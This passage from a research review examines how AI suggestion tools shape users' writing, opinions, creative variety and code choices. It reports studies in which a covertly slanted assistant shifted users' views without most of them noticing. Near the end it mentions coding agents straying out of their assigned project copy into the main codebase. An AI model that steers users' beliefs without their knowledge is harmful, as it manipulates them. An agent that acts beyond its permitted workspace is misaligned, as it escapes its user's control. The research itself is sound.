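The second row shows that the phrases changed what people wrote, not just how much they had to type. Students saw single words as predictions of what they were about to type, and phrases as suggestions of what to say. Some liked getting ideas, while others found the phrases trite and felt pushed into less creative thinking. Eleven of the 20 students preferred single words. The first two rows come from only 16 students, because the researchers left out 19 reviews that consisted almost entirely of suggestions.

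The students always had three options, so having a choice didn't stop phrases from shaping the content. The experiment didn't test whether a single phrase would have shaped it more. In a pilot for their email study, Buschek and colleagues showed four phrases at a time, and 12 of 30 people said the phrases gave them ideas about what to write.

### An assistant that takes sides

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether suggestions can also change what writers believe. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on the early language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text about a second and a half after they paused. In one of these two groups, hidden instructions steered the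 assistant to argue that social media is good for society, and in the other that it is bad. The assistant showed one suggestion at a time, which people could accept word by word, replace with a new one or ignore.

Other people then judged each sentence without knowing how it was produced. Writers with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. On average, each assistant shifted the opinion expressed in the posts by 0.5 standard deviations.

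Convenience explains some of this, since people who finished quickly moved the most. But those who spent four to six minutes on their post also moved, by 0.34 standard deviations. People wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

The effect on people's own opinions was less than half as large. In a survey at the end of the writing session, 45% of those who had used the favorable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favorable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant shifted them by 0.19. The survey was too early to show whether these changes lasted. Few people noticed the slant. Even among those who disagreed with their assistant, only 30% said that its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable.

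Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, reanalyzed the content of 1,291 of these writing sessions. If a writer saw at least one suggestion about a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the post were four times as high, and the odds that the writer covered it in their own words were 1.65 times as high. These figures probably overstate the influence, because the assistant continued what people had already written, so someone writing about bullying would get suggestions about bullying. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is firmer evidence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favorable one wrote more about global connections.

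Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them. The suggestions often arrived before people had worked out what they thought. One said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence". People asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion rather than what they believed, and vague agreement was often enough for them to accept it. Some who disagreed wrote a rebuttal, so the suggestion still determined their topic. Most felt in control because they could change or delete anything.

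An AI suggestion can affect people's wording even when a change in meaning is hard to detect. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people answer two questions about a short story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. For the analytical question, the suggestion was a complete answer. People who saw it used more of its vocabulary (an overlap of 0.128 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.104 without it) and matched its positive or negative tone about twice as often. Similarity in meaning was only slightly higher (0.71 compared with 0.67), and the difference could be due to chance.

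People's own accounts were different. Of the 37 who said they had used a suggestion, 22 said it gave them direction, and only ten mentioned wording. They may have been right, because answers about the same story are close in meaning anyway, which makes a borrowed idea hard to detect by measuring similarity in meaning. For the creative question, the AI gave only an outline, and only people's tone moved significantly closer to it. Outlines may leave writers freer, but the two questions differed in other ways too.

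### Do warnings help?

A larger study of biased autocomplete appeared in Science Advances in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people in two experiments wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who didn't. People who accepted none of the suggested text also ended up closer. About three-quarters of those who saw AI suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

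The researchers tried warning people that the AI was biased, either before or after they wrote. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The researchers attribute this to people writing the biased views themselves, since writing something down can make a person believe it. That explanation is incomplete if people who accepted no suggestions also changed their opinions, though they may still have written about the topics the AI raised.

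Warnings about AI error have worked in a different kind of task. In the three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people judged whether a patient had a disease from the mix of dark and light cells in a tissue sample. In two of the experiments, they first judged 60 samples with an AI's recommendations and then 25 alone. Those who had been told that the AI could be wrong picked up less of its bias.

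The results probably differ because those people could look at the cells and see the AI's mistake. A writer who checks "make it safer for children" will probably find that it's true. A one-sided assistant can mislead by choosing which true points to suggest, so looking for errors doesn't protect the writer. A general warning also resembles the instruction to be unbiased, which had no effect in the 1984 death penalty experiment. A more specific prompt, such as "What would someone who disagrees say?", might work better, but none of the writing studies tried one.

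Forming a view before seeing AI suggestions is more promising. In the experiment *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers chose plans for classroom situations, and those who recorded a choice before seeing the AI's recommendation were harder to mislead. When writing, Naaman also turns to AI only after putting down some thoughts. However, a person's own first idea is an anchor too, as it seems to have been for the doctors who listed diagnoses before consulting AMIE.

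### What the studies varied

None of this shows that several suggestions would sway people less than one. The table lists what differed between the groups in each writing study.

| Study | What differed | Did anyone see opposing suggestions together by design? |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues | Phrases or single words, always three | No |
| Buschek and colleagues | Number of phrases: none, one, three or six | No, and the emails weren't about opinions |
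| Jakesch and colleagues | No assistant, a favorable one or a critical one | No |
| Welzel and Vincent | AI suggestion or none | No |
| Science Advances study | Biased suggestions or none, plus warnings and ready-made arguments | Not in the published accounts |

Only Buschek and colleagues varied the number of suggestions, and they didn't measure opinions. Jakesch and colleagues varied which side the assistant argued for, but each person's assistant argued for only one. Bhat and colleagues recommend offering alternatives and showing how each would change the text, but they didn't test this.

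Two experiments with chatbots come closer, although people were discussing an issue, not writing with suggestions. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) varied the number of AI agents and kept their arguments the same. Its 93 participants discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. When the agents disagreed with them, people talking with three agents moved 0.51 points toward the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people talking with one moved slightly away (−0.16). Five agents weren't significantly more persuasive than one, perhaps because people resisted the pressure, as when one participant compared the five agents to a high school clique.

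So the same arguments can be more persuasive when they seem to come from several sources. But these agents had names and faces, and a host pointed out when they agreed. Writers may not see three gray lines of text from one assistant as a group.

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people discuss with a chatbot whether economic growth helps the environment. The chatbot always disagreed with them, always agreed, or gave one argument for and one against their view. After the conversation, 59% of people with the opposing chatbot had changed their position, which could mean moving to "not sure", compared with 31% for the balanced chatbot and 33% for the agreeing one. Pairing each opposing argument with a supporting one seems to have made it less persuasive. Since everyone used a chatbot, it's unclear how many of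 the 31% in the balanced group would have changed their position anyway.

The earlier experiment with AI-generated data analyses, in which seeing several reduced the pull of an extreme one, points the same way.

### Three suggestions on one side, or on different sides

Suppose the letter writer sees three ways to continue "Closing Main Street to cars would". A one-sided set could be "make it safer for children", "clean up the air" and "bring more people to the cafés". A mixed set could be "make it safer for children", "hurt shops that depend on drivers" and "work only if the town adds parking nearby". Each explanation of how suggestions influence people leads to a different prediction.

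| How suggestions influence people | One-sided set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| They bring reasons to mind | Stronger pull than one suggestion, because there are more reasons for closing the street | Weaker pull, because the costs come to mind too |
| People come to believe what they write | Opinion moves toward closing the street | Opinion moves toward whichever suggestion the writer uses |
| They set the topics | The letter covers more benefits | The letter is more likely to mention shops and parking, if only to dismiss them |
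| They look like a consensus | Stronger pull, unless it feels pushy | Little pressure either way |

Under every account, adding two more suggestions on the same side gives no protection, and under most of them it makes things worse. It might also hide the problem, because someone who has picked one of three may feel that they considered the alternatives.

The accounts predict different effects for the mixed set. If suggestions work by bringing reasons to mind, people should end up with more moderate views. If people come to believe what they write, they may pick the suggestion they already agree with and become surer of it. Suppose half the town rates the plan 2 out of 5 and the other half rates it 4. If using a suggestion moves each person 0.4 points further the way they already leaned, the average stays at 3, but the gap between the two halves grows from 2 points to 2.8. A researcher who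 compared only group averages would conclude that the mixed set had no influence.

To detect this, researchers would have to ask for opinions before the writing task. Jakesch and colleagues didn't, because stating a view might have committed people to it. They asked afterwards what people had thought at the start, but the assistant had slightly shifted those answers too.

Drawing more samples also won't produce a mixed set by itself. In the social media experiment, judges found that 86% of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side and 8% were balanced. If three such suggestions were independent, all three would support the intended side 64% of the time (0.86³), and the set would include an opposing one at most 17% of the time. That assistant was biased on purpose, but ordinary models can lean one way too. *IssueBench* (2025) measures such leanings with about 2.5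 million writing requests on 212 political issues.

A designer who wants different stances therefore has to ask the model for them, much as Smart Reply was designed to include both a yes and a no. This suits a question like whether to close Main Street, where reasonable people disagree. It would be a mistake for a question like whether smoking causes cancer, because one suggestion on each side would make a settled question look open.

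## Whether more options keep people's work from becoming alike

AI suggestions can improve each person's work while making different people's work more similar, an effect called homogenization. In the most direct test, access to more ideas made little difference to this similarity, even though people with several options might choose differently. Other studies suggest that it matters more whether different people see different options and who comes up with the idea.

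### Three kinds of variety

Imagine that 100 students at one school ask a chatbot for a science fair project. Variety could mean three things here:

- the projects that one student sees differ from each other (variety within a candidate set)
- the projects that one student does over several years differ (variety within one person's work)
- the 100 students do different projects (variety between people)

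Showing each person a varied set of options doesn't guarantee that different people's work will vary. Suppose a chatbot shows all 100 students in a science fair the same five projects: a volcano, a bridge, a water filter, a potato battery and a maze for snails. Sixty students build the volcano, 20 the bridge, 10 the filter, and five each the battery and the maze. One measure of variety between people is the effective number of outcomes, 1/Σp², where p is the share of people who choose each option. Here it is 1/(0.60² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05²), or 2.4, so the fair is about as varied as if the students had split evenly among 2.4 projects. An even split among all five would still give only five, while students working without a chatbot might have come up with 30.

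Even when each student gets a fresh set of options, seeing more of them can make students' work more alike if their tastes agree. Suppose the model suggests a volcano 30% of the time and seven other projects 10% of the time each. If every student gets one suggestion and accepts it, the effective number is about 6. If every student gets five independent suggestions, about 83% of them will see a volcano (1 − 0.7⁵). If they all like volcanoes best, everyone who sees one will build it, and the effective number falls to 1.4. More options can make students' work less alike when their tastes differ.

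Stories and essays rarely match exactly, so researchers usually compare their embeddings. A common score measures how close each text's embedding is to the average embedding of all the others. A higher score means less variety.

### One story idea or up to five

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had 293 people in the UK each write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults. One group had no AI help, one could request a single three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and one could request up to five ideas. Another 600 people rated the stories from 1 to 9 without knowing which writers had help. They rated novelty by how novel, original and rare a story was, and usefulness by whether the story suited its audience and could become a publishable book.

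| | No AI | Change with one idea | Change with up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty (1–9) | about 3.8 | +0.21 | +0.31 |
| Usefulness (1–9) | about 5.0 | +0.19 | +0.45 |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0–100) | 90.0 | +0.87 | +0.72 |

Access to five ideas improved the stories more than access to one, but it didn't clearly reduce the added similarity. Similarity rose by 0.87 with one idea and 0.72 with five, a difference that could easily be chance. Both increases are moderate, about half the typical spread among unaided stories.

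Writers in the experiment requested ideas one at a time instead of seeing five side by side. Those who could have five asked for 2.55 on average, and only about a quarter took all five. Every idea on a given topic also came from the same prompt, so the later ones may have offered little new. Stories in both groups were closer to AI ideas than unaided stories were, by 4.3 points with one idea and 4.1 with up to five. For writers who took several ideas, the comparison used the first they received, so having more seems to have done little to reduce the first idea's influence.

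The gains went mainly to people who had scored low on a creativity test before writing, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using AI but the stories become more alike.

Other experiments found an effect in the same direction. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, combined six results and found that AI help reduced the variety of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations. With so few results, the true average reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.3.

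### The same number of suggestions from two models

An earlier experiment suggests that the model can matter more than the number of suggestions. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short essays on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Each model offered five continuations whenever the writer asked and contributed about a third of the text in essays written with it.

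Padmakumar and He reduced each essay to its key points and measured how much these overlapped with those of other essays on the same topic. The average overlap was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT essays were significantly more alike. The sentences their writers contributed were as varied as those of people writing alone, so the added similarity came from the text supplied by InstructGPT, whose training was similar to that of today's assistants.

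### Letting an agent choose

Even with every film available, an AI agent can pick much the same ones for different people. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, asked 348 people to choose 10 to 15 items each from catalogs of 150 movies, 150 books and 150 podcasts. AI agents then chose from the same catalogs on each person's behalf. A generic agent had no information about the person, while a personalized agent had a summary of their past ChatGPT conversations. The table shows how much the agents' choices differed from people's own, in standard deviations.

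| | Generic agent | Personalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness (choosing less popular items) | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Spread across categories | +0.29 | No clear difference |
| Difference in content between one person's items | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The generic agent slightly widened the range of what each person got, but it made people's choices much more alike because it kept choosing popular items. The personalized agent made people's choices more distinctive but narrowed each person's range.

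These results rely on popularity, which is only an indirect measure of sameness. An agent that gave everyone the same obscure film could still score as distinctive. Personalization also doesn't always make people more distinctive. In a separate experiment with 1,000 Facebook users, agents chose between pages that each user already followed, and personalized agents favored popular pages slightly more than random picks did.

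When people chose films for themselves, the order of the films in the catalogs hardly changed how distinctive or varied their choices were. Some people saw a random order, some an order set by a generic AI, and some an order set by a personalized one. The AI had a much larger effect when it made the choice than when it only arranged the options. This may not hold for people looking for a story idea, because they don't always know what they want, whereas people know a lot about their taste in films before they open a catalog.

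### Different options for different people

If people's work becomes alike because they all draw on the same few ideas, one remedy is to give different users different ideas. Wan and Kalman (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment with this change in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*. They invented ten personas with different backgrounds and tastes, such as a Caribbean comedy lover, and had GPT-4o write 30 plots as each persona. Each writer who asked for help received plots picked at random from all 300.

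The AI ideas no longer made the stories more alike. Similarity was 90.6 without AI, 90.1 with access to one plot and 90.2 with access to up to five. Again, five ideas did no better than one. With only 97 stories, the small drop from the score without AI could be chance, but an increase as large as the one Doshi and Hauser found is unlikely. The model and the way it produced the plots had also changed since the original experiment, so the personas may not explain all of the difference.

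Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, tested mixtures of models and personas on a larger scale. One task was to give a creative explanation of why stars might be disappearing from the sky. To check their measure of variety, the researchers had three people take sets of 20 answers from two such tasks and group the answers that expressed the same idea.

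| Source of the 20 answers | Average number of different ideas |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 7.5 |
| One model, copied unchanged | 1.8 |
| Ten models with varied personas, copied unchanged | 7.2 |
| People using ideas from one model | 7.7 |
| People using ideas from the ten models | 8.5 |

Mixing models and personas restored nearly all the variety lost when people copy the AI. In the main experiment, mixing mattered much less when people wrote the final answer themselves. The form of the help could explain the apparent conflict with Doshi and Hauser, whose writers also wrote their own stories. Those writers received whole plots, while the ideas in this experiment were phrases of three to five words. *Timing Matters* (2025) likewise recommends that AI offer fragments early and complete solutions later.

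The loss also depends on how many people use the AI. If an AI answer differs from a human one as much as two human answers differ from each other, variety falls only between pairs of people who both used the AI. When a share x of people use it, those pairs make up x² of the total. Copying from one model cut variety to about a third of the human level by the researchers' main measure, so

variety ≈ 1 − 0.67x²

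where 1 is the level without AI. If 10% of people copy, the loss is less than 1%. If half do, it is about 17%. In a related test, half of the participants chose to copy the AI when offered the option, and variety fell by 16%. A small trial of a new assistant could therefore look harmless even if universal use would destroy most of the variety.

Giving models different personas has limits as a way to increase variety. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, found that three models produced less varied stories, slogans and uses for everyday objects than people did. Varying the model's persona helped in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and raised the variety of GPT-5.4's phone slogans from 18% to 93% of the human level. However, the study did not have people write anything using these outputs. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity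 fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, gave models personas based on the backgrounds of real writers, and the best model reached only 75% of those writers' variety.

There is also little evidence that tailoring AI help to each user keeps people's work from becoming alike. *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) argues that personalization counteracts sameness in marketing campaigns. But people with personalized help scored about the same as people with generic help (52.3 and 53.7) on the measure the paper uses to show that AI-only campaigns are too similar.

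### Writing one's own idea first

Dong and Yakura also tested at which stage of writing AI should help. They asked 644 people to write metaphors, each with a short explanation, for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. Some worked alone. Some saw five AI-generated metaphors before writing and could use, adapt or ignore them. Others wrote their own metaphor first and then saw five AI-generated explanations for it. The table shows how close each metaphor was to the average of its group, so lower numbers mean more variety.

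| Writers | No AI | Five AI metaphors first | Own metaphor first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Other first languages | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

People who saw five AI options at once still wrote similar metaphors, but the study had no group that saw only one, so it didn't test whether five options lead to more variety than one. Writing their own metaphor first preserved nearly all the variety in people's metaphors. But when the explanations were included, their texts were about as alike as those of people who had started from the AI's metaphors.

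The experiment didn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of the kind of help, because the AI never suggested metaphors to people who had written their own. Some of them might have switched if it had offered five alternatives afterwards. Writers also have a reason to prefer being given metaphors, even though the results are less varied. Metaphors from the AI raised native speakers' ratings for novelty and surprise by 4.8 points on a 100-point scale, while explanations alone raised them by 2.9. For the other writers, explanations alone didn't significantly improve ratings.

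### When becoming alike is a gain

Convergence is good if people converge on something better. When a question has one right answer, much of the variation in people's answers comes from mistakes. If 100 nurses calculate the same dose and get 30 different answers, most of those answers are wrong. Similarity also does little harm when nobody compares the results, as when two families send nearly identical thank-you notes to different grandmothers.

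Azad and Baten express this as a formula for what a person loses by using the same AI as others:

loss = γ × (1 − e^(−XΔ))

Here γ is how much being different is worth in the task, X is the number of others using the same model, and Δ is how much more alike two of its outputs are than two people's. For slogans from GPT-5.4, Δ is 0.33. A company would lose 28% of the value of being different if one other user had the same model, and 96% if ten did. The researchers assumed this formula for how the loss grows and didn't measure it in a real market. But it shows why the same model could suit fire extinguisher instructions, where γ is close to zero, and be a poor source of slogans, which have to stand out.

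For harder problems, becoming more alike can help or hurt people's work, depending on how closely the parts of the problem are linked. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated 100 researchers who each had to make 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as how to screen a drug and how to run its trial. For ten of the decisions, an AI advised everyone to copy the most successful researcher. The advice reduced the variety of approaches by about 25% on average, but it still led to better results when those ten decisions had little to do with the other ten and researchers didn't consult the AI too often. When the two sets of decisions depended heavily on each other, the advice helped little at best, and frequent use did harm.

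Researchers who could explore only a few of the 20 decisions themselves benefited most from the AI. Those who could explore 15 often gained at first but ended up worse off than they would have been without it, because everyone settled too early on a decent solution.

The simulation also tested two remedies. Copying a randomly chosen researcher from the top 10% helped only when the two halves were fairly independent. Advice based on each researcher's other decisions helped in a wider range of cases, but the simulated AI giving it could always identify the best next change, which no real system can do. Handing out different options at random may be enough for story ideas, but a research plan also has to suit the team that will carry it out.

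## How programmers use several completions or solutions

Programmers choosing between several solutions can run them as well as read them, whereas someone comparing cover letters can only read. One wrong output is enough to reject a program, however convincing it looks. But programmers often choose by reading anyway, and reading several programs is hard work.

### From one completion to several agents

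Coding tools offer alternatives in four main forms.

| Form | What the programmer sees | How they choose |
|---|---|---|
| Inline completion | One continuation in gray at the cursor | Press Tab to accept it, keep typing to reject it, or press a key to see another |
| Side panel | Up to ten completions in a separate pane | Copy one, or parts of several |
| Paired completions | Two continuations, one above the other | Press Tab for the upper one or Shift+Tab for the lower one |
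| Parallel agents | Several finished versions of a change to a project | Compare the versions and keep one |

Designers have also tried offering alternatives for small pieces of code. *Quality Estimation & Interpretability for Code Translation*, from 2020, describes a prototype shown to 11 software engineers. The prototype marked a model's low-confidence words in red and offered other translations in pop-up menus.

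### Knowing what to write, or looking for ideas

GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, offered inline completions and a side panel soon after its release in 2021. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers use it on tasks such as building a chat program. They found two modes of use. In acceleration, programmers know what they want to write and use the AI to type it faster. In exploration, they don't know how to proceed and use the AI to find out what is possible.

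People who were accelerating usually took or rejected the inline completion within moments, and they rarely opened the side panel. Long suggestions annoyed them. One participant rejected a 16-line suggestion after four seconds, saying "Oh God, no". Three participants had turned Copilot off before the study, partly because its suggestions distracted them.

Fourteen of the 20 participants used the panel when exploring. Some picked one completion, while others took fragments from several. One participant, who had forgotten how to declare a hash map in Java, copied only the line that declared one. But five disliked the panel because it was a separate window or took too much effort to read, and one of them wanted it to highlight the differences between completions. The order of the suggestions also affected how some participants read them. One studied the first suggestion closely and skimmed the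 others, and another assumed that the top one must be the closest match.

Some participants treated repetition across suggestions as a sign of confidence. One accepted a call to an unfamiliar networking library because it appeared in every suggestion they had read. Repetition is weak evidence that a call is correct, since a model can repeat a systematic error, but a programmer can test the call by running it.

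The study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether the panel led to better code. It also used a version of Copilot with a far weaker model than today's. Still, the two modes are a good reason not to show everyone the same number of options. Barke and colleagues suggest short, high-confidence completions for people who are accelerating, and better ways to compare alternatives for people who are exploring.

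### One translation or five

Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2022), in *Better Together?*, directly tested the effect of the number of options. They asked 32 software engineers to translate code from Java to Python in two 30-minute tasks, one with AI help and one without. For the task with AI help, half of the engineers got one AI translation and half got five. All the AI translations contained errors. The researchers counted how many methods (named blocks of code that each do one job) worked correctly at the end.

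| | One translation | Five translations |
|---|---|---|
| Methods that worked | 50.2% | 51.6% |
| Frustration (1–20) | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| Mental demand (1–20) | 10.4 | 14.1 |
| Unhappy with the number | 3 of 16 wanted more | 9 of 16 had too many |

AI help was clearly useful, since only about a third of methods worked without it. But four extra translations made the work more frustrating and mentally demanding without significantly improving correctness. The study had only 16 people per group, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

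One likely reason is that the extra translations offered little benefit. The researchers used four sets of five translations, and in three of them, no translation had more working methods than the single translation that the other group saw. Two of the sets did include a translation with clearly fewer errors per line, and participants could combine methods from several translations, but finding the good parts meant comparing five long, similar files. Many participants also never ran their code, though running it would have revealed many of the errors.

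### Seeing what each suggestion does

Running code takes effort too, especially with five versions to try. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) built an editor that removed most of that effort. Seventeen people used it to choose from five suggestions. For eight of them, the editor showed the values that a suggestion produced at each line and updated them after every edit. The other nine had to press a Run button and add commands to print any values they wanted to see.

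One task was to find the most common pair of neighboring letters in a DNA sequence, taking the alphabetically first if there was a tie, and none of the five suggestions was correct. The other task was to calculate statistics from a table about dogs, and two of the five suggestions were correct.

All six failures to judge the suggestions properly were among the people without live values. On the DNA task, three people accepted a program that handled ties wrongly. One never ran it. The other two ran only one suggestion, so they didn't see that other suggestions gave different results for the same sequence. One of those two also relied on a code comment that wrongly described the order as alphabetical. On the dog task, three people ran out of time before they finished checking. One of them had run all five suggestions but lost track of which ones looked good.

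The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, so live values may not prevent such failures as reliably as these results suggest. The evidence that they reduce effort is better. On the dog task, people with live values spent a median of 14% of their time in the suggestion panel, compared with 30% for the others, and reported less mental demand and frustration. They had no such advantage on the DNA task, where they still had to fix the program after finding the mistake. Everyone saw five suggestions, so the study doesn't show whether five were better than one.

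### Why most people took the upper completion

Copilot Arena, an add-on for a popular code editor, showed programmers two completions from different AI models while they did their own work. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) ranked ten models using 11,604 choices by 1,642 programmers, who picked the upper completion 86% of the time.

The median time to accept the upper completion was six seconds. Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that people weren't just pressing Tab automatically, but six seconds is also long enough to read one completion and ignore the other. People took nine seconds to choose the lower completion, and longer when the two were similar, which suggests they were comparing them. Those who chose the upper one took no longer when the two were similar. Tab is also the easier key to press, and the one programmers already use to accept a single completion.

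The researchers randomized which model's completion appeared on top so that position wouldn't distort the ranking. Their ranking formula has no term for position, so the correction depends on this shuffling. Shuffling treats the models equally, but it doesn't make people compare the completions. Suppose 72% of votes go to the upper completion only because of its position, and the remaining voters compare carefully and choose each position equally often. The upper completion then gets 86% of the votes (72 plus half of 28). If the careful voters prefer model A to model B 70% of the time, A still gets only about 56% of all votes, because the position-driven votes split evenly between the models.

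The real gaps between models were about that small. According to the published estimates, the top-ranked model would beat the bottom-ranked one only about 55% of the time. The models may have been close in quality, or many votes may have had little to do with quality. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reused the data but kept only votes for the lower completion, because people may have accepted the upper one without looking at the other.

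Offering a second completion can delay the first. Copilot Arena waited until both were ready before showing them, and people were less likely to accept either one as the wait grew. The study had no group that saw only one completion, so it can't show whether sometimes getting a better completion was worth the delay.

### Letting tests choose

A system can use tests to shorten the list before anyone reads it.

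1. Generate several programs for the same request.
2. Run them all on the same inputs.
3. Reject any that crash or give an output known to be wrong.
4. Group the rest by their outputs.
5. Show one program from each group, along with an input on which the groups disagree.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for the letter-pair task. Two crash, and the other eight differ only in how they handle ties.

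| Rule for ties | Programs | "aaab" | "banana" | "cab" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last pair found | 4 | aa | na | ab |
| First pair found | 3 | aa | an | ca |
| Alphabetically first pair | 1 | aa | an | ab |

If the only input is "aaab", all eight programs are in one group, and the system will probably show a wrong one. Adding "banana" separates the first rule from the other two, and adding "cab" separates those two from each other. The programmer now has three programs to consider instead of ten, and can reject two by deciding what the answers for "banana" and "cab" should be. Choosing the largest group would have picked the wrong rule.

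Grouping doesn't require knowing the right outputs in advance, but it does require inputs that expose differences between the programs. Programs in the same group can still differ in speed, security or readability. In the study by Ferdowsi and colleagues, 10 of the 17 participants said they preferred short or readable code, qualities these tests don't measure.

### How much tests can gain

If each of four programs has a 40% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the probability that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. With perfect tests, the system would find a correct program whenever there was one.

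Failures are rarely independent, though. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of success per attempt on half of all requests and a 10% chance on the other half. The average is still 40%, but the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct falls to 67%. In the extreme case, the model always succeeds on 40% of requests and always fails on the rest, so extra attempts don't help.

Weak tests reduce the gain further. The table shows how often the system delivers a correct program from four attempts if it picks at random among those that pass the tests.

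| | Independent failures | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect tests | 87% | 67% |
| Tests that pass a quarter of wrong programs | 70% | 57% |

More attempts can't make up for weak tests. If failures are independent, 55% of programs pass the weaker tests (the 40% that are correct plus a quarter of the other 60%), and only 73% of those are correct. Even with a hundred attempts, the system would deliver a correct program at most 73% of the time. Results could be worse if one model writes both the programs and the tests, because it may misread the request the same way twice. For example, a model that overlooks the rule about ties probably won't write a test for it.

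### Several agents on one task

Coding agents can edit files and run commands on their own, so each attempt may change a whole project. In October 2025, Cursor's *New Coding Model and Agent Interface* announced that the company's code editor could run up to eight agents on a single prompt, each in its own copy of the project. OpenAI's agent, Codex, had gained a similar feature that June. *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes OpenAI's advice to use the feature to explore solutions and "pick the best approach".

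Codex and Cursor both still offered parallel attempts in 2026. In May, OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* described a setting that requests up to four attempts at a task. In September, Cursor's *Worktrees* described a command that gives one task to several models. Cursor doesn't add any of the results to the main project until the user picks one.

Models also help programmers choose between attempts. In December 2025, Cursor added a judge that recommends one attempt and explains why. A Cursor employee wrote that the judge looks at each solution's logic and checks it against the existing code, but doesn't specifically consider its size, style, design or cost. Gomes (2026) describes a newer version in *Replacing 12K LoC with a 200 LoC Skill*, a talk about rebuilding the feature at Cursor. One agent starts the others, waits for them to finish, then criticizes or grades their work and helps the user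 choose. It can also combine parts of different attempts on request.

A combined program is new code, so the tests need to run again even if all the originals passed. The old feature enforced a limit that kept each agent inside its own copy of the project, but the rebuilt one relied on instructions. Gomes says that weaker models sometimes strayed into the main copy during long sessions. Changes from an attempt the user rejects could then end up in the project anyway.

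These sources don't show how many developers read every attempt and how many just accept the judge's choice. Gomes says the people who use separate copies are an advanced subset of Cursor's users, but gives no figures. One user on Cursor's forum found the attempts difficult to compare because the agents sometimes chose very different file names and structures. Another saves the results from two or three models and has a strong model extract the best parts. A third never runs several agents and always picks the best model.

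Tests are more dependable than an AI judge for making the first selection. *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (Vaughan, 2026) gives a script that saves an attempt only if it passes the integration tests, which check that the project's parts work together. A judge can consider requirements that the tests miss, but it may share the agents' mistakes, particularly if it uses the same model as they do.

### What it costs to review large changes

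Programmers often don't need to read every attempt in full. Suppose reviewing one large change takes 20 minutes, each of four attempts has an independent 40% chance of being correct, and the reviewer always recognizes a correct one. If the reviewer needs only one correct change, each method below finds it 87% of the time.

| Method | Average number reviewed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Review all four | 4 | 80 minutes |
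| Stop at the first correct one | 2.2 | 44 minutes |
| Run the weaker tests, then review those that pass until one is correct | 1.2 | 24 minutes |

Even weak tests save a lot of reading here, because we assume the reviewer catches the wrong programs that pass them. A real reviewer will miss some, and one who stops early won't see later attempts that might be simpler or easier to maintain. For a website's appearance, looking at all four attempts may be worthwhile, since a glance at each page shows much of what matters.

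The attempts also have to differ. In *Multi Agent Planning (LLM Council)*, another post on Cursor's forum, a user reports that four agents produced plans with only very subtle differences. A developer who reads the plans first can notice this in a few minutes, before the agents build four versions of the same idea.
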